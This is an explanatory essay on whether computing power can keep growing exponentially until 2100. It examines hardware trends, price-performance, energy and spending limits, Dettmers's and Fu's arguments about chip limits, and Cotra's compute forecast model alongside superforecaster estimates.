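# Could computing power keep growing exponentially until 2100, and at what cost?

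## What is growing, how fast, and what growth until 2100 would mean

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that computers do, or could do at full speed. It has grown roughly exponentially for more than a century, from punched-card machines through vacuum tubes and single transistors (tiny electrical switches) to integrated circuits, which carry many transistors on one piece of silicon. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that compute will keep growing this way for decades, since developers have improved AI systems largely by training them with more of it.

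Whether computing power can keep growing exponentially until about 2100 depends on how many new hardware ideas engineers can still find, and on how much money, factory capacity and electricity people will put into computers. It also depends on what is supposed to grow and how fast. Much of the disagreement comes from people not specifying either.

### Units and measures

The usual unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training an AI model (calculating the model's internal numbers), and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

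A FLOP takes less circuitry when the numbers involved have fewer bits (binary digits). Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times faster without better transistors. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce the number of bits further, so part of the recent growth came from a source engineers cannot use again.

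Moore's law is the best-known trend in computing and the one people most often apply too broadly. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The law is an observation about manufacturing, not a law of nature, and it doesn't describe speed or energy use.

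For about thirty years, transistor counts, speed, cost and energy use improved together. Robert Dennard of IBM had worked out in 1974 that shrinking transistors could keep the power used per area of chip constant, so each generation was denser and faster without running hotter. This relation broke down in the mid-2000s. Clock speeds stalled at around 3.5 billion cycles a second, and designers have since had to get most of their extra speed from more circuits working in parallel. The four measures no longer move together, but "Moore's-law pace" is still a handy name for the doubling of any quantity every two years.

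Two other measures matter more for the long run. Price-performance is the compute that a dollar buys, and energy efficiency is the compute per joule of electricity. A joule is one watt for one second, so FLOP per joule is the same as FLOP per second per watt. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a period that starts with vacuum tubes, before the chip was invented.

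### Four trends at four speeds

The number of transistors per chip is now growing the slowest. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, announced its Rubin chip in January 2026 with 336 billion transistors (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). Its 2024 predecessor, Blackwell, has 208 billion (PCIM News, *Final transistor count update of 2025*, 2025). The count therefore grew by a factor of 1.6 in about two years, a rate at which it doubles in nearly three years. Pat Gelsinger gave the same figure for the industry in a talk at MIT when he ran Intel (TechSpot, *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*). Rubin also needs two pieces of silicon to reach its total (Tom's Hardware, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*), so even this pace depends partly on packaging as well as on smaller transistors.

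Price-performance has improved faster. Compute per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Growth since the early 2010s has been slower, at about 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. This longer record is a safer guide for projections over decades, because the recent figure rests on three years of uneven progress. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

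Computing performance per dollar can grow much faster than transistor counts. Nvidia's H100 (2022) cost six times as much as its P100 (2016) and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it was about a hundred times as fast, with only about five times as many transistors. Much of the difference came from specialised circuits and from calculating with shorter numbers. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, the veteran chip analyst Hutcheson (2025) says that the cost of each area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If he is right, transistors have stopped getting cheaper, and future gains may have to come more from these other improvements.

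The compute used to train the largest AI models is the fastest-growing of the four trends and gets the most headlines. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold a year. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Better chips account for only part of this growth. Developers also use more chips at once and run them for longer, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

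Such records can grow faster than the world's supply of compute only while a few developers take a growing share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers that probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly faster than the total. The fivefold trend will therefore end within years, and we can infer very little from it about 2100.

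The trend that matters most over a long horizon is the world's total AI compute. Nobody can measure it directly, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates it from company accounts, prices and press reports. It converts each type of chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its top speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. The method leaves out phones and ordinary computers but still counts retired chips. By this count, the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier.

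Growth has slowed since the start of the boom. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 a year since 2024. They put the figure at roughly 6 for 2023, when Nvidia's new H100 met the demand ChatGPT had created. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two chip generations, as Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by July.

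The 2.5 is the growth rate of new capacity, not of the total stock. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, 2026 brings roughly another 33 million, for a total of 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 stock. In 2027 the stock grows by a factor of a little under 2.6. Whatever the starting point, its yearly growth eventually settles at 2.5-fold, the same rate as the additions.

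The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. For Nvidia's chips alone, it found growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. A factor of 2.5 a year is a fair summary of the boom, but the boom is only a few years old.

### Two identities

Two equations hold whatever happens to technology or the economy:

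- compute added in a year = spending on hardware × price-performance
- compute per second = power × energy efficiency

Compute equals spending times compute per dollar, and it also equals electricity use times compute per joule. Both equations are true by definition, since the dollars cancel in one and the joules in the other. Each splits a forecast of compute into two forecasts that we can check separately. Someone who expects compute to grow a thousandfold must also expect the changes in spending and compute per dollar to multiply to a thousand, and likewise the changes in electricity use and compute per joule.

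Recent figures fit the spending identity well. The capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) of the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49, the recent growth in price-performance, gives 2.5, which matches the growth in new AI capacity. Using the slower, longer-run price-performance gain of 32% would give 2.2. The match is partly luck, because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and for computers that do other work.

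The power identity multiplies power capacity by operations per joule. An H100 does up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips, so it does about 1.4 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Multiplying the two gives about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, the same as twenty million H100s at 2 × 10^15 operations per second each. This checks the units more than the data, because Epoch AI also works out power use from chip sales and because real machines seldom reach their top speed.

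Epoch AI's figures disagree on how fast the energy efficiency of chips improves. Its usual figure is 40% a year, which means a doubling in about two years, but its guide to AI chips pairs 40% with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. In the guide's example, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every two and a half years, which lies between the other two rates.

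The energy efficiency and price-performance of AI chips have improved at about the same rate, so the power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat. As long as this holds, growing compute faster than chips improve will require spending and electricity use to rise in the same proportion.

### The arithmetic to 2100

There are 74 years between 2026 and 2100. In that time, a quantity that multiplies by g each year grows by a factor of g^74, and one that doubles every two years doubles 37 times.

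| Pace | Doubling time | Growth by 2100 | What grows at about this pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 9-fold | The world economy, on a common assumption |
| Doubling every 3 years | 3 years | 3 × 10^7 | Transistors per chip today |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 8 × 10^8 | Price-performance since the early 2010s |
| Doubling every 2 years | 2 years | 1 × 10^11 | Moore's law as stated in 1975 |
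| 49% a year | 1.7 years | 7 × 10^12 | Price-performance since 2023 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 3 × 10^29 | New AI capacity since 2024 |
| 5-fold a year | 5 months | 5 × 10^51 | Compute for the largest training runs |

Small differences in the growth rate become enormous over so many decades. The two estimates for price-performance differ little over a single year but by a factor of 8,000 by 2100, so only the rough size of these exponents can be trusted.

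Still, by 2100 the gap between growth at Moore's-law pace and growth at the boom's pace would be 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), far too wide for any such uncertainty to close. Even if chips keep improving as fast as they do now, spending would have to rise 68% a year to keep new capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output (the value of everything produced in a year). At that rate, it would exceed the whole of world output in under ten years, assuming the economy grows 3% a year. Even if efficiency improved 40% a year, the machines would need around 10^29 watts by 2100, several hundred times the output of the Sun. The boom's pace therefore cannot plausibly last until 2100, but this does not rule out slower exponential growth.

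At a Moore's-law pace, if spending on compute grew only as fast as an economy growing 3% a year, it would contribute a factor of 9 by 2100. Price-performance would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.5 × 10^10 by improving 37% a year, which is between its long-run rate and its recent one. Energy efficiency gains of 40% a year would cover nearly all the growth, so power use would only need to double. Neither rate is faster than the industry has recently achieved, but the industry would have to sustain them for 74 years on hardware that is already approaching physical limits.

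Growth is more likely to change pace than to follow any single row of the table. If the boom lasts another ten years at 2.5-fold a year and growth then drops to 3%, compute in 2100 would be about 60,000 times what it is today. The slower Moore's-law pace, sustained until 2100, would produce about two million times more than that.

### Acceptable to whom

Even if physics permits this growth, it may cost more than it is worth or more than people will tolerate. An "acceptable" cost can mean three things, each with its own test.

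Every kind of hardware eventually runs out of improvements, and the next kind must be ready to manufacture by then for growth to keep its pace. If it arrives ten years late, growth at the Moore's-law pace of one doubling every two years misses five doublings, a factor of 32. Whether it arrives in time depends on physics and research, so a society's willingness to pay isn't enough.

Someone must also be willing to pay. Usually that means investors who expect a return, though it can mean a government that spends taxpayers' money for prestige or defence. A country could put half its output into chips and power stations, as countries at war have put huge shares of theirs into weapons, but it would need a similarly strong reason.

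The third test is whether the people who bear the side effects consent to them, and an inventive, profitable project can still fail it. In 2025 the demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for the makers of phones, cars and game consoles, and the buyers of those goods had no say. Neighbours of a data centre may face noise or higher electricity bills, and everyone shares the heat, the emissions and any risks from what the computers do. Votes, permits and compensation are imperfect substitutes for consent, and most of the people who will be alive in 2100 cannot vote yet.

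People hold four main views on whether computing power can or should keep growing exponentially until 2100. Some think chips have only a few large gains left, so growth will fade however much anyone spends. Others expect growth to slow to a rate economies can afford, because spending on compute cannot outgrow world output for long. A third group argues that new kinds of hardware, together with research and factories that AI largely automates, can sustain fast growth through the century. A fourth holds that the burdens and risks are too great even if the world can afford the growth, because the people who would bear them have not agreed to do so.

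## The view that computer hardware is nearly exhausted

People who hold this view accept that chips will improve again next year, but they argue that engineers have already made most of the large improvements possible and that money will not buy many more. The chip industry itself gave a similar warning roughly ten years ago.

### The industry's warnings

From 1992 to 2015, chip makers published a shared forecast of the technology they would need, later called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The last edition, released in July 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). The previous edition, from 2013, had still shown the gate (the part of a transistor that switches the current) getting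 shorter after 2020, as Semiconductor Digest pointed out. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that the forecasters still expected chips to get denser, because manufacturers would layer transistors vertically.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, had been more pessimistic in September 2015. Its report *Rebooting the IT Revolution* projected that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. It also projected that memory chips would need more silicon wafers than the world's known supply could provide, according to Nextgov's *Exploding IoT has semiconductor industry calling for government help* (2015).

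Both projections assumed that demand would keep growing while technology stayed the same. Power Magazine reported that the energy projection assumed "current benchmark performance for energy efficiency", but efficiency has improved a great deal since. If today's AI data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 0.1% of the energy the world is expected to produce in 2040. The Semiconductor Industry Association also had a purpose in publishing the report, which it used in *Tech, Academic Leaders Call for Robust Research Investments* (2015) to ask for a large public-private research programme.

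After 2020 chips kept getting denser, but at about half the pace of Moore's law. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, which is close to the largest piece that chip-printing machines can make. Nvidia's Rubin, four years later, has 168 billion on each of its two pieces, about twice as many. Gates shortened little in that time, and much of the gain came from packing transistors closer together. New transistor designs also came late. HPCwire reported that the roadmap forecast transistors whose gate surrounds the current on all sides for about 2019. Samsung began producing them in 2022.

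The roadmap was roughly right about size, and its economic warning has held up well. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Sarah Constantin noted that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011 and had since risen.

### The "transistor cliff"

Constantin asked what this would mean for AI, and expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030 for two reasons. The first was that smaller transistors need less energy to switch, and once that energy is as small as the energy of random thermal motion, they turn on and off by themselves. She cited an estimate that silicon reaches this point when gates are 4 to 5 nanometres long. The second was that the machines that print chip patterns with light would reach their limit around 2029, according to a forecast she cited by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the successor to the ITRS.

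Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gave similar dates, using a simple model of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The model assumed that transistors could shrink no further than roughly the size of a silicon atom. It predicted that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 already reaches about 7 × 10^13.

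Constantin's most pessimistic scenario was based on the slow growth of memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. In twenty years, bandwidth had grown only 30-fold, while the arithmetic speed of chips had grown 90,000-fold. She calculated that if developers allowed the time spent on memory to double at most, the compute in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030 and seventeenfold by 2040. She wrote that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 in this scenario.

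OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and the largest training runs passed Constantin's threefold limit long before 2030. Her calculation failed mainly because every chip comes with its own memory, so developers who buy more chips also get more total bandwidth. She had offered the calculation as one scenario among several, and had listed software that uses memory less as a way around the limit. But the gap she described between arithmetic and memory is real, and a more recent argument starts from it.

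### Dettmers's argument

The best-known recent case that hardware is nearly exhausted is Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods of running AI models with numbers stored in fewer bits. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything people can, but his argument about hardware can be judged separately from his prediction about AGI.

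The argument begins with the difficulty of moving data. A computer has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed to combine numbers but help much less with moving them, which Dettmers says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. This is why chips have several levels of cache, or on-chip memory. The larger levels use the same technology as the smaller ones but are slower because their data sits farther from the arithmetic circuits. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He argues that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

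Moving data now takes far more energy than computing with it. John Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* gives figures from earlier work by Mark Horowitz. Reading from the nearest cache takes about nine times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and reading from the farthest cache takes about ninety times as much. Accessing memory outside the chip takes 1,200 to 2,400 times as much. A chip can therefore work efficiently only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

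Dettmers then claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that designers can add only once. His list includes

- 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit, then 4-bit
- Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time
- high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor
- a unit that moves data around while the arithmetic continues

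With these in place, he expects the remaining gains to come from better connections between chips within a rack (a cabinet of computers) or a data centre, and to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, he expects only better stacked memory and cheaper packaging.

He supports this with a general rule that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. The rule may well be true, but we can't predict from it when progress will stop. Chips improved exponentially for decades while the industry spent more and more on them.

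### How far numbers can shrink

The argument about shorter numbers is the easiest to check. A number with n bits has at most 2^n possible values, so 16 bits allow 65,536 values, 8 bits allow 256 and 4 bits allow 16. Sixteen values can be enough for an AI model if each small group of numbers shares a scaling factor, which stretches the values to fit that group.

NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training a large model with the company's version of this 4-bit format is 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, and running one is up to three times as fast. Converting the DeepSeek-R1 model from 8 to 4 bits lowered its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning by about one percentage point and slightly raised its score on a mathematics test.

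The gain from 4-bit numbers depends on the format, however. A rival to Nvidia's 4-bit format needed 36% more training text to reach the same result. If both formats run at the same speed, the extra text cuts a 1.9-fold gain to 1.4-fold.

Number formats can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits (four possible values) and then to 1 bit (two). If both halvings worked perfectly and each doubled the speed of chips, chips would become four times faster, which is four years of growth at the pace of Moore's law. Dettmers doubts that chips will gain even that much, because his own experiments suggest that any further change of format will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He may be too pessimistic about 2-bit numbers, but even four years of growth would cover little of the 74 years until 2100.

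### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply. Fu says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and often less than 10% is used when finished models answer users. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the unused speed. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely come into use.

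One of Fu's examples is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculated a utilisation of about 37% for the same model. The two sources may be using different peaks. DeepSeek trained the model largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and these chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a run with 37% utilisation against the 16-bit peak has about 18% against the 8-bit peak.

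Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but much of the speed goes unused because of the problem Dettmers describes. Arithmetic circuits often stand idle, waiting for data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), lists memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips among the main limits of current hardware. It also shows that designing a model around those limits helps.

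The room for improvement is also finite. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, equal to less than five years of growth at the pace of Moore's law, and no real program reaches 100%. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Even that would equal only about thirteen years of growth at the same pace. Fu's point about larger clusters concerns how many chips people buy, so it does not show that the chips themselves will improve. His reply is a good answer to someone who expects AI to stall in 2027, but it gives little reason to expect growth to continue until 2100.

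### What the newest hardware shows

Nvidia's Rubin, due to ship from autumn 2026, is a useful test of whether chips can get faster without using shorter numbers, because it uses the same 4-bit format as Blackwell. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in training and five times as fast in running models. The fivefold figure may rely on skipping zeros in the calculation, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood assumes, so 3.5 is the safer number. Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors, so its designers clearly still found other ways to increase speed after the move to 4-bit numbers.

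The claim that price-performance peaked in 2018 also looks wrong. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Progress was faster before 2020, when the A100 was already about ten times better than the P100. The following five years added a factor of 3.7, or about 30% a year.

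Dettmers could answer that these are peak speeds and that memory is too slow to sustain them. Comparing whole machines shows how strong that objection is. Nvidia's DGX-1 of 2017 had eight GPUs and a list price of $149,000. A Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and costs nearly $8 million after a recent price rise, according to the newsletter The Signal.

| | DGX-1 (2017) | Vera Rubin rack (2026) | Gain per dollar |
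| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, converted to 16-bit FLOP per second | 1 × 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^17 | 12-fold |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 7.2 | 1,584 | 4-fold |

The gain is about 31% a year in arithmetic and about 17% in bandwidth. Adjusting for inflation would raise both a little. A chip in the DGX-1 had to perform about 280 operations for every number it fetched from memory to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, while Rubin has to perform about 800. So GPUs did not peak in 2018, but bandwidth, which is what Dettmers worries about, is improving much more slowly than the headline speeds.

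The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth widened again with Rubin, which trains models 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell but has only 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. Meanwhile, Nvidia has started to treat the whole data centre, rather than the single server, as the unit of computing. This fits Dettmers's view that the remaining gains are in the connections between chips. It is too early to tell whether he is right that these gains will run out by 2027.

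Prices could also fall without better technology. Google's TPU v6e chip offers 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's figures, largely because Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Competition could shrink that margin. Even if chip designs stopped improving, chips would become cheaper to make as factories finished paying for their machines and learned to waste less silicon. But a cheaper chip of the same design uses just as much electricity, so this kind of growth would soon depend on the supply of power.

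### The record of failed predictions

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades, and their dates have usually been too early. In the 1980s many engineers expected printing with light to fail for features smaller than about a micrometre, but factories now print features dozens of times smaller. Forecasters tend to know the obstacles to the current technique better than they know the techniques that will replace it. This is a good reason to distrust any particular date, including Dettmers's 2027.

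The record is much weaker evidence that growth will continue. Many of the pessimists were right about the specific trends they described. Clock speeds did stall, and transistors did stop getting cheaper. Computing kept improving because engineers found gains elsewhere, and Moore's law seemed to survive partly because people began to use the name for other trends. Warnings can also prove wrong because the industry acts on them. If it expects to reach a limit in ten years, it will spend money on getting around it.

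The number of obstacles chipmakers have overcome also doesn't show how many more they can overcome. Most earlier obstacles were limits of one way of making chips, and a better method could remove them. Better methods can help much less once a transistor is only a few atoms wide.

On a generous estimate, the gains that people in this debate still expect multiply to a factor of 20,000. Constantin thought that stacking circuits in layers could give a factor of ten by 2030 and perhaps another ten in the following decade, and that specialised chips could give up to another factor of ten. Shorter numbers would contribute a factor of four and full utilisation a factor of five. Some of these gains overlap, and chip makers have used part of them since 2023. Even the full 20,000 is only about 14 doublings, which would last until the mid-2050s at the pace of Moore's law. Reaching 2100 would take 37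 doublings, so the other 23 would have to come from hardware that nobody sells yet or from buying far more of the hardware that already exists.

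## The view that growth will slow to what economies can pay

Even if engineers keep improving hardware, spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy for long. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, compute grows at the combined rate of hardware improvement and economic growth. If chips improve 32% a year and the economy grows 3%, compute grows about 36% a year and doubles every two and a quarter years.

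That is only a little slower than Moore's law, so people who hold this view expect the boom to end but something like the old trend to continue.

### Cotra's model

The most fully worked version comes from Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Half of her model concerns how much compute such training would need. The other half is a forecast, running to 2100, of the compute in the largest single training run. Cotra multiplies the compute that a dollar buys by the dollars that someone will spend on the run, and she assumes that

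- a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025
- the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP
- the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending on it then doubles every two years
- spending cannot exceed 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which grows 3% a year.

In some later copies of the model, spending doubles every 2.5 years. Rohin Shah's summary, posted under the draft, and Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report both give two years. The figure for 2100 is the same either way, because spending reaches the cap in about 2042 with a two-year doubling time and in about 2047 with 2.5 years.

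A straight extrapolation of these inputs gives three periods, starting from a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

| Period | Compute per dollar | Spending on the largest run | Compute in the largest run | Size of the run at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 to 2042 | +32% a year | +41% a year | +87% a year | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 2042 to 2078 | +32% a year | +3% a year | +36% a year | 1 × 10^36 FLOP |
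| 2078 to 2100 | no change | +3% a year | +3% a year | 2 × 10^36 FLOP |

Cotra models each input with a smoother, logistic curve, which rises by a steady percentage at first and then flattens as it nears its maximum. Growth therefore slows gradually before 2042 and 2078 instead of stopping abruptly in those years.

Over the 75 years, the largest run grows about five-billion-fold, or 1.35 times a year on average. At the pace of Moore's law, the run of 2100 would be about 35 times larger. The shortfall arises because compute per dollar doesn't keep improving at the same rate after 2078, not because spending is limited. If that rate continued, the run of 2100 would be more than 400 times larger than the model projects, which would exceed the Moore's-law figure. So even in a model built around what people can afford, the result for 2100 depends mostly on how far hardware can improve.

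### Where the ceiling and the cap came from

Cotra acknowledged that the price ceiling is the weakest of these inputs. She called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and trusted them only until about 2040. According to Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), under her ceiling, compute per dollar can improve by roughly six orders of magnitude, half as many as computing had gained since the 1960s.

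For the first twenty years she could at least name where the gains would come from. Heim lists the factors:

- 3 from more efficient transistors
- 6 from designing chips for AI, of which 2 comes from 8-bit numbers and 3 from keeping memory closer to the arithmetic
- 2 from chip makers spreading their research costs over longer product generations
- 2 from buyers spreading the purchase price over more years, since old chips take longer to become obsolete
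- 2 from economies of scale and further specialisation.

The five factors multiply to 144, while halving every 2.5 years for twenty years would require a factor of 256. Two of the five also appear only if chips improve more slowly, which makes them awkward to rely on in a forecast of steady improvement.

No such list exists for the years after 2040. A further improvement of more than 10,000-fold would have to come from optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing, quantum computing or something nobody has thought of yet. On a generous count, the gains that people still expect from ordinary chips multiply to a factor of perhaps 20,000, and Cotra's ceiling is about a hundred times higher.

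Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar would require a huge gain in energy efficiency as well as cheap manufacturing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, so even free chips would have to perform almost 3 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. That is about 20,000 times what Nvidia's H100 achieves in 16-bit arithmetic. Cheaper electricity would reduce the gain needed, but it would still be huge unless prices fell a very long way.

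The spending cap has a firmer basis. Cotra inferred from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme that a government could spend 0.5% to 0.75% of national output a year for about four years, though summaries of her report differ on the exact share. She expected transformative AI to be worth more than either project, so she rounded up to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's output in total. If the final training run takes a fifth of that money, it can cost 1% of one year's output, or about $2.2 trillion in 2100.

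She estimated how fast spending would approach the cap from how much money a company could raise. The large technology firms of 2020 held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, were worth close to $1 trillion and could perhaps borrow half their value. A run costing $100 billion or more seemed affordable by 2040.

Shah thought this was the most people might spend, and that they would probably spend less. A $1 billion training run in 2025 implied a project of around $10 billion, which he found remarkably high because it was about 40% of Google's yearly research budget when he was writing. A $10 billion project no longer seems so large, with AI capital expenditure approaching $1 trillion a year.

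The cap is also less restrictive than it seems, because it applies to one run by one project, and the industry already invests several times that share of American output. Because the cap is a share of output, it would rise faster if AI made the economy grow faster than 3%.

### What other forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. A few questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with the median answers of the thirty or so superforecasters who answered those questions.

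| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, raised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

Part of the disagreement on price comes from the wording. The tournament's question was about the retail price of a chip at its launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts big buyers get, which she put at a factor of two or three. She also counted gains specific to AI, such as shorter numbers, that the question left out. Cotra and the forecasters do disagree about later decades, mostly about whether some new technology will arrive. The forecasters knew about optical and quantum computing but gave them less weight, and worried more about physical limits,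 scarce materials and a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

To forecast spending, many of the forecasters took the cost of current runs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra started from what companies and governments could afford and worked backwards. According to Hadshar, spending affected the output of Cotra's model more than any other input the tournament covered. Putting the superforecasters' medians into the model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

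The effect on compute is smaller than one might expect. The superforecasters answered only for dates up to 2050, but if their rates held until 2100, the largest run would grow 29% a year and reach about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. That is 450 times less than in Cotra's model, or about nine doublings. Part of the gap arises because the superforecasters started from a run 16 times smaller. At their pace, runs would not reach Cotra's price ceiling before 2100, so growth would stay exponential throughout, unlike in her model.

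By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had already passed the tournament's forecasts for 2024, both for the cost of the most expensive training run and for compute per dollar. The forecasters finalized their answers at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses the error. But adding a little to current costs is a poor way to forecast at the start of a boom, so it's reasonable to give their spending forecasts little weight.

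### How Cotra's inputs have fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI figures compiled by John Crox. She came close on the growth of spending and of compute per dollar. She ignored the length of training runs, which developers have since extended, so training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year rather than the roughly 2.8-fold her inputs imply. Her serious mistake was underestimating how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result (she expected a gain of 30% a year, and it was about 200%). That made her date for transformative AI wrong, but it has no direct bearing on how much compute people can buy.

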